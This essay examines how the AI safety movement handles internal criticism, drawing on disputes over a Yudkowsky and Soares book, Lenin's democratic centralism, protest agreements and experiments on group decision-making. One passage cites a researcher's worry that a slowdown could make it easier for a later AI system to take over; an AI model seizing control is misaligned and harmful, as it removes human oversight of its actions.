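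Shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Soares offered its endorsements as further evidence. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admitted that other groups had responded less well. Few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly.

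This shows that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning, which many in the movement had doubted. It is much weaker evidence that they will act on one, because a retired official risks far less by endorsing a book than a senator would by voting for a worldwide halt.

Soares's other example was SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters, some of whom were his friends, to say much more about extinction and ask for stronger rules. They did not, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the friends concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, which he thought was natural if its supporters said that everyone might die and then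 asked only for annual reports. He recognised that the episode fitted both views, so it didn't show which was right. Even after the endorsements arrived, the friend pointed out that courage might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a supplement to the book, Soares adds that listeners tend to notice when someone argues from a concern that isn't his main one, and that remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop superintelligence. He also thinks there is too little time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to this one. He therefore treats a short timeline as a reason to speak now, while advocates of restraint treat it as a reason to avoid quarrels. He and Yudkowsky admit there that they have no expertise in politics.

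People can show courage in Soares's sense while being courteous, and without agreeing with him. One reader who disagreed with him on many points still thought that people should work out which view they hold with confidence and state it without embarrassment. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener then finds it awkward to object, which defeats the purpose if the speaker wants open debate.

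One person who briefs European policymakers on AI thought the movement was arguing about the wrong problem. He estimated that about 2% of the officials he meets know the subject well enough to have an opinion, another 10% have mostly heard it dismissed, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it. He would therefore rather have more people talking about it than better agreement on what to say.

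### When few would discuss slowing AI

Until about 2023, few people in AI safety seriously considered trying to slow the technology down, a strategy that many in the movement now favour. Alexander said in his 2022 essay that when he wrote about AI safety, readers asked him about slowing AI more than anything else. The movement treated the AI companies almost as colleagues, as if environmentalists and oil companies belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

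Alexander considered the case for turning against the AI companies "pretty slim", for several reasons. A campaign to shame them would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. American regulation would not bind China. The companies also paid for good safety research, gave the researchers access to their newest models, and might agree to further precautions. The movement also needed to recruit AI researchers, who might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

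Some of these reasons were weaker than they looked. When Alexander objected that an agreement with China sounded really hard, people in AI policy asked him whether it was harder than solving the technical problem of alignment, and he conceded the point. The specialists he asked about the overall plan couldn't tell him what it was. They thought someone else was working on it, or replied, "Maybe the plan is a secret." If it is secret, outsiders can't criticise it or even find out whether it exists.

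In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered these arguments and many others in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022). She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. In her experience, people dismissed the idea of slowing down AI with "of course not" and then avoided thinking about it further. She was struck by the double standard of colleagues who were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people.

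Grace used a simple game between two players to examine the fear of losing a race. A player who builds loses one unit. If either builds and it ends in disaster, both lose ten more. If there is no disaster, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%. Building alone then brings an average loss of 1, worse than the 0 each gets if neither builds. But if the other player is going to build anyway, building too brings an average loss of 6, while holding back brings a loss of 10. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, so an agreement not to build can hold. With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other player does only if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and it is never the better choice if the chance is above 90%.

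Anyone could have done this arithmetic years earlier. Grace made up the numbers and didn't claim they described the real world. Her point was that a conclusion people treated as obvious depended on quantities they hadn't tried to estimate.

She also objected to the word "defecting", which people used for any attempt to slow AI against the wishes of friendly AI researchers. She argued that those researchers presumably didn't want to destroy the world either, and that they had no right to endanger it. Safety advocates who feared how the companies would respond should, in her view, say "we might get punished" instead of calling their own caution a betrayal. In this case an appeal to loyalty seems to have kept people from examining a strategy.

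Opinion then changed quickly. A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, thought that the essay had probably been very influential, and that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it appeared. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, and millions of people were seeing what AI could do, so it is hard to separate the effect of Grace's arguments from that of ChatGPT.

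The change doesn't by itself prove that the earlier silence did harm. A public campaign in 2018 might have failed and made the idea look foolish for years. The new view's popularity also doesn't make it correct. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a slowdown could make it easier for a later AI system to take over, partly because more computing power would be available by then. The reviewer who praised Grace's essay was uneasy that people were now opposing AI with arguments about jobs and copyright that would count against many useful technologies. It is also unclear how much silence there was. Alexander cited two posts that argued for slowing AI, and reported that people in the movement often asked why they weren't trying to do so. Grace warned that she could see only her own part of a large community.

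Still, the movement probably lost time it could have spent preparing. Habryka argues that building the political machinery for a halt takes years, so people should have started long before one was politically possible. More than 200 people worried about the risk went to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from the inside. He thinks that if they had worked on a halt instead, there would now be more draft treaties and more negotiation between the United States and China. Judging by his remarks on Anthropic, Alexander would expect that choice to have done more harm than good. An earlier debate might not have settled the disagreement, but people would have chosen their careers after hearing both sides.

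### Asking to be contradicted

Some leaders have asked for criticism. Yudkowsky told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that he had often criticised their movement in private, and felt guilty that they had never had a chance to refute him. Before writing up the criticism, he wanted to check one of the beliefs behind it, that Open Philanthropy and Oxford's effective altruists had put the arrival of powerful AI much too late, badly underestimated the danger, and let these views control funding.

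He got useful answers. MacAskill said that he had been wrong about timing, but that in 2017 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had expected powerful AI within about 15 years. Ord then shared the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had privately estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Their middle estimates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the median of the eight was 2034. Ord concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another respondent, thought that Yudkowsky was broadly right about how others' beliefs had differed from his, but that he overstated the difference and included too much blame in a request for facts. Yudkowsky thought a funder had used its influence to promote bad forecasts, while Cotton-Barratt thought the researchers involved had published their reasoning so that others could argue with it.

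Yudkowsky had said in advance that he would change his mind if someone who expected AI sooner, and thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial grants at Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT. He did not care whether it had tolerated dissenters, invited them to give talks or kept asking them to parties. Ord's figures don't show whether any dissenter had such control, because the institute's staff did not run Open Philanthropy. But the difference between tolerating dissenters and giving them power matters for the whole case for openness, because leaders can permit all criticism without acting on any of it.

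Members of the movement have also discussed an essay rejecting its whole approach on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium Magazine in January 2025, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that campaigners against AI had only ever accelerated it and were about to do so again. One reader on LessWrong doubted that so many people, under so much uncertainty, could ever have a single coherent plan, or that they should want one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed poor decisions and incompetence among AI safety leaders, including the bungled attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, but defended slowing AI because it would give people time to learn from smaller disasters.

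### When criticism is unwise

A person may have the right to publish an attack on an ally and still be foolish to do it, because the attack is inaccurate, badly timed, or aimed at someone who doesn't deserve it. One participant in the dispute of April 2026 thought that Bensinger's post and Alexander's reply both got so much wrong that most people would be better off never having read either. Habryka, the head of LessWrong, was so distressed by Alexander's reply that he wrote, at five in the morning, that he was seriously considering quitting that day.

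Mill considered misrepresenting an opponent's opinion one of the gravest offences in debate, but he noticed that people constantly do it in good faith. He also noticed that calls for moderation usually protect the prevailing opinion, since hardly anyone objects to rudeness towards an unpopular minority. For both reasons, he thought the public, not the law, should judge each case. Leaders who want to decide which criticisms are too unfair to publish face a similar difficulty, because many of the criticisms will be about them.

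But critics can do a lot to restrain themselves. After Bensinger published his criticism, Shlegeris replied angrily, and Bensinger had to apologise for sounding as if he was criticising people he already thought reasonable. Yudkowsky's charge against the same funder was at least as serious, but before writing it up he asked the people concerned whether his facts were right.

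## Rules that allow debate in some places and limit it in others

A leader who dislikes infighting can allow debate but ask critics to limit where, when, how and to whom they speak. Socialists, anarchists and civil rights campaigners have tried such limits, and some of their disputes about these rules resemble the ones in AI safety.

### A separate place for argument

In September 2025, during the dispute over the reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong commenter proposed that people keep criticizing the book on LessWrong but campaign everywhere else, including X, Facebook, newspaper opinion pages and the websites of MIRI and PauseAI. The commenter thought it was reasonable to ask for one exempt website.

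Under this rule, a critic can say anything on the forum, even that the whole campaign is a mistake, but she can't say it to the general public. LessWrong's moderators could protect debate on the site by stopping campaigners from crowding out argument. They couldn't enforce the ban on public criticism, because nobody controls what LessWrong's users write on X.

Some critics of the book already behaved roughly this way. One recommended it to acquaintances who might read it, and would have promoted it to a larger audience, without the nitpicking, if they had had one. Another criticised only the book's presentation because they assumed LessWrong readers already accepted its argument, and later somewhat regretted not saying so at the top.

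The proposal was a reply to a defender of the book, who called the idea fair but doubted that people separate their writing this way, because the movement's members usually publish the same content on every platform. Even if they didn't, a journalist or a senator's aide can read LessWrong. An aide who reads a researcher's enthusiastic post on X about a treaty, and then finds her four objections to it on the forum, will wonder what she really believes. Rob Bensinger's complaint about experts who tailor their views to their listeners would apply to her, but not to someone who only left out a quibble about the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. The rule therefore suits small complaints much better than objections that might change a legislator's vote.

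Keeping debate and campaigning in separate places also requires a place to campaign. Another commenter complained that the only sizable community sympathetic to MIRI was devoting itself entirely to fine points. Someone else replied that LessWrong is not an activist community and shouldn't become one, but was unsure whether people should build more activist communities elsewhere.

### Argument before a decision, unity after it

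In 1906 the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party adopted a rule much like the LessWrong proposal, and Lenin attacked it. The party contained two rival factions, Lenin's Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks. After a congress meant to unite them, local organisations asked how far they could criticise its decisions. The Central Committee, which had a Menshevik majority, replied that members could say anything in the party press and at party meetings, but that at public political meetings they should not agitate against the congress's decisions or call for action contrary to them.

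Lenin (1906), in *Freedom to Criticise and Unity of Action*, found it odd that a member could urge people to defy the party congress at a party meeting but couldn't give his full opinion of it at a public one. He wanted the limit to depend on timing rather than place. The congress had decided that the party should take part in elections to the Duma, Russia's parliament. Lenin argued that members could criticise that decision anywhere before an election was announced. During the election, nobody could criticise it anywhere or tell people not to vote, because this would endanger the campaign. He called this principle democratic centralism. Criticism also had to stay within the principles of the party's programme at all times.

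This rule lets critics speak while the decision can still change, and if the action has a clear end, they know when they can speak again. A party can also enforce the rule by expelling people who break it.

But much depends on what counts as an action. An election ends on a known day, but a campaign for a treaty may last for years, and leaders who dislike criticism can describe almost anything as part of it. A modern preface to *Freedom to Criticize and Unity of Action*, on the website Red Sails, says that useless communist institutions can be recognized because they repress discussion while accomplishing nothing specific.

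Lenin's support for open criticism may also have depended on who was in charge. In April 1905, at a congress that the Mensheviks boycotted, he wanted to expel them, according to the Trotskyist group Bolshevik Tendency's *Party, Faction & "Freedom of Criticism"* (2021). Most delegates found this too extreme and voted to let the Mensheviks stay if they accepted the majority's leadership and party discipline, but the Mensheviks refused. A year later, when the Mensheviks controlled the Central Committee, Lenin was defending the rights of critics.

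In 1921, when the Bolsheviks governed Russia, a party congress adopted Lenin's resolution banning organised factions. Officially, members could still criticise as individuals, but they could no longer organise around a shared criticism, and the ban remained in force after any particular action ended. Under Stalin, people who opposed the leadership risked their lives. The comparison has limits because an AI safety group can't arrest anyone, but the people who benefit from a temporary restriction often decide when it ends.

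The AI safety movement as a whole could hardly adopt Lenin's rule, because it holds no congress. If one organisation decides to campaign for a treaty, a researcher at another has had no vote and no obvious duty to follow the decision. The rule makes more sense within a single group and for a short time. The Congress of Racial Equality, an American civil rights organisation, told its members to obey the authorised leader during an action and take any criticism back to the group later. PauseAI could reasonably ask the same of its marchers during a march.

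### Keeping criticism out of the media

Protesters at the 2008 Republican National Convention in St Paul, Minnesota, agreed on a different rule, which allowed criticism at any time but limited who could hear it. At earlier mass protests, supporters of direct action had clashed with other demonstrators. Some pacifists had attacked militants or helped the police against them, according to *Going It Alone* (2009), a sympathetic account by the anarchist group CrimethInc. In February 2008, anarchist and antiwar groups drafted the St Paul Principles to keep this from happening again.

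The groups promised to respect one another's plans and a "diversity of tactics", an activist phrase for letting each group choose its own methods. They would keep different kinds of action apart in time or space, oppose state repression, and refuse to help the police against activists. They also agreed that "debates or criticisms will stay internal to the movement" and that they would not publicly denounce fellow activists or their events.

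Others could do little to a group that broke the agreement except refuse to work with it, but the agreement seems to have held. CrimethInc. says it spared anarchists needless bickering over whether they respected the local community, and reports that organisers of many kinds still refused to denounce militants after the convention. Anarchists who favour militant protest would naturally count this as a success, but a pacifist who thought the militants had spoiled the march might have wanted to criticise them.

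People argued about such agreements again during Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of finance that began in 2011. That November, the Alliance of Community Trainers, a group of activist trainers, published *An Open Letter to the Occupy Movement*. The trainers had taken part in many protests that allowed a diversity of tactics, but thought the phrase had become "an easy way to avoid wrestling with questions of strategy and accountability". They wanted protesters to debate their tactics and then make an explicit agreement for each action, so that people would know what they were joining. They also warned that a mass movement starts to shrink once it adopts the secrecy that attacks on property require. A ban on public criticism involves less secrecy, but it still makes it harder for newcomers to find out what members disagree about.

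In February 2012 the journalist Chris Hedges, a supporter of Occupy, published "The Cancer in Occupy", an article attacking black blocs, which are groups of masked protesters in black clothes, some of whom damage property. Someone asked Sue Ann Martinson, who edited the antiwar blog WAMMToday in Minneapolis and St Paul, to delete her copy of the article. She published readers' replies in *Dialog & Controversy over Chris Hedges' article "The Cancer in Occupy"*. The replies show that less than four years after the convention, activists in the same cities disagreed about what they had promised. Two readers thought the article was exactly the kind of divisiveness that the Principles were meant to prevent. A third praised both the article and the Principles, which he took to mean that groups wouldn't interfere with each other. A fourth agreed with all the criticisms of Hedges but opposed deletion,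 and asked for an extra disclaimer next time. Martinson left the article up.

The article caused distress in New York. The Nation's *Paint the Other Cheek* reported that some people quit the movement, and that one organiser felt her friends were the targets of a witch hunt. But members of the group that planned Occupy's protests also held an open discussion, where strict believers in nonviolence and more militant protesters found they had more in common than they had thought. Hedges was unrepentant, and said he had wanted to trigger a discussion and had done so. He deserves only part of the credit, because the group was already working on a new agreement about conduct during protests.

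The Principles also had defenders. Flash, in *A Principled Stand on Diversity of Tactic*, argued that the protesters' strength lay in solidarity. David Graeber, an anthropologist who helped plan Occupy Wall Street, made a more practical case in a reply to Hedges that Martinson reprinted in part. When organisers impose a code of conduct, he wrote, some groups break away in indignation and act more militantly than they otherwise would, without coordinating with anyone. This is a good reason to keep talking to militants, but it doesn't obviously follow that nobody should criticise them to a reporter.

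It is also unclear what "internal" means on the internet. A later activist guide, *St. Paul Principles*, extends the ban to social media, arguing that public disputes hurt organising and help adversaries. People in the AI safety movement break this version of the rule every day. Under it, Bensinger and Scott Alexander would have had to hold their April 2026 argument in private, and the readers who corrected them both would not have seen it.

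### How critics express themselves

Other rules let critics say what they like, to anyone, provided they say it fairly. One was the request that reviewers state their agreement with Yudkowsky and Soares before their doubts. Another is PauseAI's refusal to make personal attacks, which it explains in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

A more demanding rule requires critics to describe an opponent's view in terms the opponent would accept. On the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, a critic of PauseAI wrote that its protesters call Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When a reader asked for evidence, the critic provided a video in which protesters chanted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were reckless, and that several AI companies "suck". The critic conceded the error but claimed to be roughly right. Another reader thought "reckless"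 was a fairly tame chant. Correcting the word meant they could argue about whether the actual chant does any good.

In the Marxist handbook *Constructive Criticism*, Lyons tells critics to be concrete and explain their purpose, but asks the person being criticized to do the paraphrasing. This is a good addition, because a leader who has to restate an objection can't easily dismiss it without listening to it. Neither version works if the other side is too vain, as when the head of an AI company accepts no description of his strategy except "responsible".

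Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI, wants critics to think about relations between other people too. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, published on 9 March 2026, he distinguishes conflict from enmity. Parties in conflict may still look for a solution that suits both, which enemies generally don't do. He argues that announcing that two leaders want to destroy each other makes them a bit more likely to be enemies if they believe it, even if it was already true. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try, and with AI the result could be catastrophic.

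Critch thinks the harm depends heavily on how and where a person speaks. Telling a colleague who has no connection to two leaders that they hate each other does very little harm. Telling colleagues who are connected to them does more, and saying it in a meeting where both sides are present does even more. The most harmful of these is telling one of the leaders, in a prominent post, that the other hates him and wants to destroy him.

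His public example was a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch was surprised that so few people objected. He proposes that readers enforce the rule themselves, without a ban, by replying gently that a post seems more likely to inflame a conflict than to resolve it. But Critch co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he had already called for "less vilification of OpenAI" in the full title of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Someone who hopes for a grant from the fund may take even a gentle reply from him as a warning.

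Several people disputed his argument. One pointed out that hostility can be one-sided, and that if AI executives already treat politicians as enemies, politicians may be worse off not knowing it. A defender of Critch replied that such warnings can help, but that Yudkowsky had attacked both Hegseth and Amodei and was provoking both sides. Another reader gave the example of Altman and Amodei, and thought their relationship obviously goes beyond ordinary competition. Officials attend summits and researchers write plans on the assumption that the two men can work together. If everyone who knows better keeps quiet to avoid making things worse, those plans will be based on a mistake.

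A third reader wrote that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that no compromise with them is possible. Someone replied that a critic can say a person is doing a terrible thing without calling him a terrible person. Someone who comes to think of himself as evil may do other evil things, and people who might have talked him out of them may not try. This distinction is probably more useful than Critch's broader warning, because a critic can apply it without predicting how two powerful people will feel about each other. But critics will sometimes have to discuss character. Whether Altman keeps his word matters a great deal to anyone thinking of relying on it, and a rule against discussing this would restrict what critics say as well as how they say it.

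### One protest under four rules

Suppose a campaign group decides on 1 June to block the entrance to an AI company's office on 20 June. A safety researcher outside the group hears about the plan on 8 June and thinks the protest will backfire, because passers-by will side with the employees who can't get to work. Under each rule, she would have a different way to raise this objection.

| Rule | Where | When | To whom | How |
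|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | On a specialist forum | At any time | Anyone who reads the forum | As she likes |
| Time | Anywhere | Before 1 June or after 20 June | Anyone | As she likes |
| Audience | In meetings and private messages | At any time | Other activists, but not the press or public | As she likes |
| Manner | Anywhere | At any time | Anyone | Agreement first, a fair account of the plan, no stoking of hostility |

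The rule about place lets her speak at once, but perhaps to the wrong people, because the organisers may never look at LessWrong and a reporter who covers AI may well read it.

Under the rule about time, she is already a week too late to object, although the organisers could still improve the protest. Democracy Uprising's *How to make sure your disruptive protest helps your cause* argues that the public's response depends above all on how well onlookers understand and relate to the cause, and therefore on how organisers present it. The organisers could still repaint their banners on 19 June. A sensible version of the rule would stop her from urging people to stay away but let her suggest better banners. She also couldn't have objected before 1 June, because she didn't know about the plan. A group that hides its plans from the police usually hides them from critics too, so it has little right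 to expect those critics to stay silent afterwards.

Under the St Paul Principles, she would have to take her criticism to the organisers, which is probably where she should start. They can answer her, and if she has misunderstood the plan, no one else needs to know. But if they ignore her, she can't warn the public. She can't even say publicly on 21 June that the protest failed, because the Principles set no date after which public criticism may resume. The next group to plan a blockade would have to learn of the failure through private conversations.

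The rule about manner would let her talk to a reporter. She could say that she shares the protesters' fear of extinction, that they are blocking the door to draw attention to it, and that she expects the blockade to annoy the people they need to persuade. The organisers might still prefer a private insult to this polite public criticism, because however kindly she puts it, the headline on the morning of the protest will probably be that an AI safety researcher expects it to backfire.

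If a movement adopted all four rules at once, she would have almost no way to object to its plan. She wouldn't have heard of the plan, and she could raise objections only courteously, in May, and on a forum closed to the public.

She would do better to write politely to the organisers on 8 June. If they go ahead, she could keep quiet for the last few days, when her criticism can do little to improve the protest, and publish her assessment afterwards. But if she discovers that the blockade would shut the building's only fire exit, she should tell whoever can prevent it. That might mean the police, though the St Paul Principles would probably forbid her to help them.

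## Whether dissent leads groups to better decisions

People who allow dissent assume that a group decides better after hearing it. Mill thought so because the critics might be right, but he didn't say how much a group would gain. A short calculation shows the size of the gain for an ideal group.

Suppose a leader has to choose between two strategies and asks some advisers to vote. Each adviser has a 70% chance of picking the better strategy, independently of the others. A majority of three advisers is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90% of the time. If all nine copy the leader, who is also right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time.

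For an odd number *n* of advisers, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* advisers are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. With three advisers, the chance that all are right is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.441, so the chance that a majority is right is 0.784. Philosophers call this result the jury theorem, and it comes from work by the French mathematician Condorcet in the 1780s.

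Copying the leader half the time does more damage when each adviser decides separately when to copy. If all nine advisers defer to the leader on the same half of the questions and think for themselves on the rest, their vote is right about 80% of the time. If each adviser instead tosses a coin on each question to decide whether to copy the leader, who has no vote, the majority is right only about 75% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each of these advisers has just a 35% chance of being right, and the majority is wrong in about five cases out of six.

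Advisers can also share a mistake without copying anyone. People in the movement read many of the same books and forums. Suppose that on one question in five they all rely on the same misleading report and get the answer wrong. Then the group can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many advisers it has and however good they are on the other questions.

The theorem also assumes that each adviser does better than a coin toss. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine advisers is right 27% of the time, so a bigger group does worse. Accuracy that low is plausible even among well-informed people, since those who disagree about whether Anthropic has helped can't all be right.

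The theorem relies on independent judgement, which isn't the same as open debate. Advisers who vote by secret ballot and never speak to each other meet this condition, while advisers who argue for a week may all end up agreeing with the most fluent speaker. The theorem therefore gives leaders a reason to collect opinions before they announce their own. But debate lets people combine what they know, which a ballot doesn't, and psychologists have tested how well it does this.

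### Ideas from groups and from people alone

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working separately, counting repeated ideas only once. The people working separately produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, all with pairs, found no difference. These results contradict the 1957 claim by Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone, provided nobody criticises.

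Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own in Tübingen to find out why. In the first, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, four boys talking together came up with about 32 different ideas, while four boys in separate rooms came up with about 84 between them. The boys in separate rooms also had more good ideas, about 13 compared with 3.

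Fear of being judged was one possible reason. In the second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone. Some believed judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that other students would watch a recording in class. They averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students who expected no audience. The effect was no larger on politically awkward topics, though Diehl and Stroebe had expected it to be.

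The main cause was having to wait for a turn to speak. In the last experiment, 60 students tried to think of ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when anyone else was speaking, and could speak only when the lights were off. Four such students produced between 38 and 46 ideas, depending on whether they could hear each other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four students who had the same lights but could ignore them produced about 103. A later review, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, says there is overwhelming evidence that groups produce fewer ideas, and fewer good ones.

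The largest problem, having to wait for a turn to speak, affects the movement's meetings more than its debates on forums. Fear of judgement affects both. A junior researcher who posts a half-formed plan for a treaty knows that her next employer may read it. The type of problem probably matters too. In two laboratory experiments, Schooler found that individuals explored more possibilities than groups when the problem was poorly defined, but not when it was well defined and had a fixed solution. Preventing extinction from AI is a very poorly defined problem, so a leader who wants new strategies should ask people to write them down separately before anyone meets.

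Osborn's ban on criticism is a separate question, because people could produce ideas alone and criticise them afterwards. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that the ban helped. For *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues asked 52 groups of women at Berkeley and 39 groups of students in Paris for ways to reduce traffic congestion. Each group had five members, one of whom only took notes. The researchers told some groups not to criticise, told others to debate and even criticise each other's ideas, and gave the rest no advice.

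In 20 minutes, the groups told to debate produced an average of 23 ideas, those told not to criticise 21, and those given no advice 18. The difference between 23 and 21 could easily be chance. Afterwards the students wrote down any ideas they had kept to themselves or had just thought of. With these included, the debating groups did produce more ideas than the groups told not to criticise, though only about 7.4 per person to 6.9. Nemeth and her co-workers counted ideas without rating their quality. Their experiment is decent evidence that permission to criticise doesn't reduce the number of ideas a group produces, and weaker evidence that it increases the number.

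Later work suggests that the benefit depends on how people in the group regard each other. In *Cooperative Criticism*, Jared Curhan, Tatiana Labuzova and Aditi Mehta argue that people take criticism well when they are cooperating and badly when they are competing. One of their experiments used 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in a real controversy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Criticism can improve brainstorming and creativity, study suggests* reports that when the researchers encouraged criticism, cooperative groups produced 16% more ideas and competitive groups 16% fewer. Observers also rated the ideas as 17% more creative in cooperative groups and 23% less creative in competitive ones.

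This result is awkward for both sides of the movement's argument. Members all want to prevent extinction, but they compete for grants, staff and legislators' attention, and some think their rivals are making extinction more likely. A leader could read the result as a reason to forbid criticism between rival camps, or as a reason to reduce the rivalry, for example by assuring critics that their funding doesn't depend on winning the argument.

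Personal quarrels seem to be harmful in either setting. HEC Paris' *Not All Team Fights Kill Creativity* describes research in which they made teams less cohesive and did more harm when they involved the most important members. When Alexander's reply to Bensinger left the head of LessWrong thinking of quitting, the dispute had probably gone beyond criticism that improves ideas.

### When each person knows something different

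Debate ought to help most when each member of a group has information that the others lack. Psychologists study this with a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which no member can identify the best option from her own information, but the group could by pooling what everyone knows.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave such a puzzle to groups of three German students, who had to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only six points about each candidate. They saw three good points and three bad ones for the best candidate, and four good points and only two bad ones for each of the others.

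The students first chose a favourite candidate alone. The researchers used these choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best. They also gave a few groups all the information from the start, to check that the puzzle was fair.

| Opinions before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
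| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, the members told each other whom they preferred and chose him without mentioning any information about him or the alternatives. Having one dissenter helped a group as much as having all three members disagree.

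The evidence that dissenters help even when they are wrong is fairly weak. Nearly three-quarters of groups with such dissenters still chose badly, and their advantage over groups that agreed barely reached statistical significance. When Garold Stasser and William Titus invented the puzzle in 1985, they found no benefit from disagreement, as 12% of their divided groups solved it, compared with 24% of their united ones. The benefit of a dissenter who is right is larger and more convincing, though some of it may come from those groups having sharper students, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would spot the best candidate alone.

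The movement resembles this puzzle in that its members know different things. A lobbyist hears what senators say in private, a researcher at an AI company sees how carefully her employer tests its models, and an arms control specialist knows which terms of a treaty inspectors could verify. If everyone at a meeting already favours the treaty, the lobbyist has little reason to bring up the senator who told her it would never pass. She is more likely to mention him if someone asks whether the treaty is a good idea.

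### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A leader who wants the benefits of disagreement without actual opponents might appoint a devil's advocate. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in an experiment that she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a case about compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. In some sessions, one of these people argued for much higher compensation than everyone else. Participants learned either that she sincerely believed this or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both versions.

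Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) explain in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that, in an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. They then measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. A sincere dissenter did better than three versions of the devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe what she was arguing. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement was also better than devil's advocacy at stopping groups from seeking only information that supported their favourite option.

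Nemeth's explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* is that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending, whereas one sincere challenger frees others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. But an appointed critic still seems better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions, although they suspect that some of the improvement may come from the structure it gives to a discussion.

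The movement has many sincere dissenters, so it rarely needs to appoint any. An organisation probably loses more than it gains if it dismisses a researcher for opposing its treaty campaign and then pays a consultant to list the campaign's weaknesses.

### Groupthink

The best-known theory of groups that agree too easily is groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis developed it from American policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He thought members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives, especially when a leader makes a preference clear.

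The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that most tests rely on people's later ratings of how a group behaved. Raters who know that a decision failed and believe that conformity causes failures may remember less dissent than there was. Even accurate ratings don't show whether the lack of dissent caused the failure. The theory is also hard to test in a laboratory because its terms are vague.

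The pilot experiment supports one part of Janis's account, because groups that agreed at the start shared less information and chose worse candidates. It did not test whether close friendships or a forceful leader make these problems worse. People who warn the movement about groupthink usually worry about these factors, because so many of its members share friends, funders and employers. They may be right, but they need evidence beyond the theory's reputation.

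### Agreeing too early

Communication can lead a group to a worse decision. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two options and learn from each other's results. In his model, less communication can keep them from all settling too early on the worse option.

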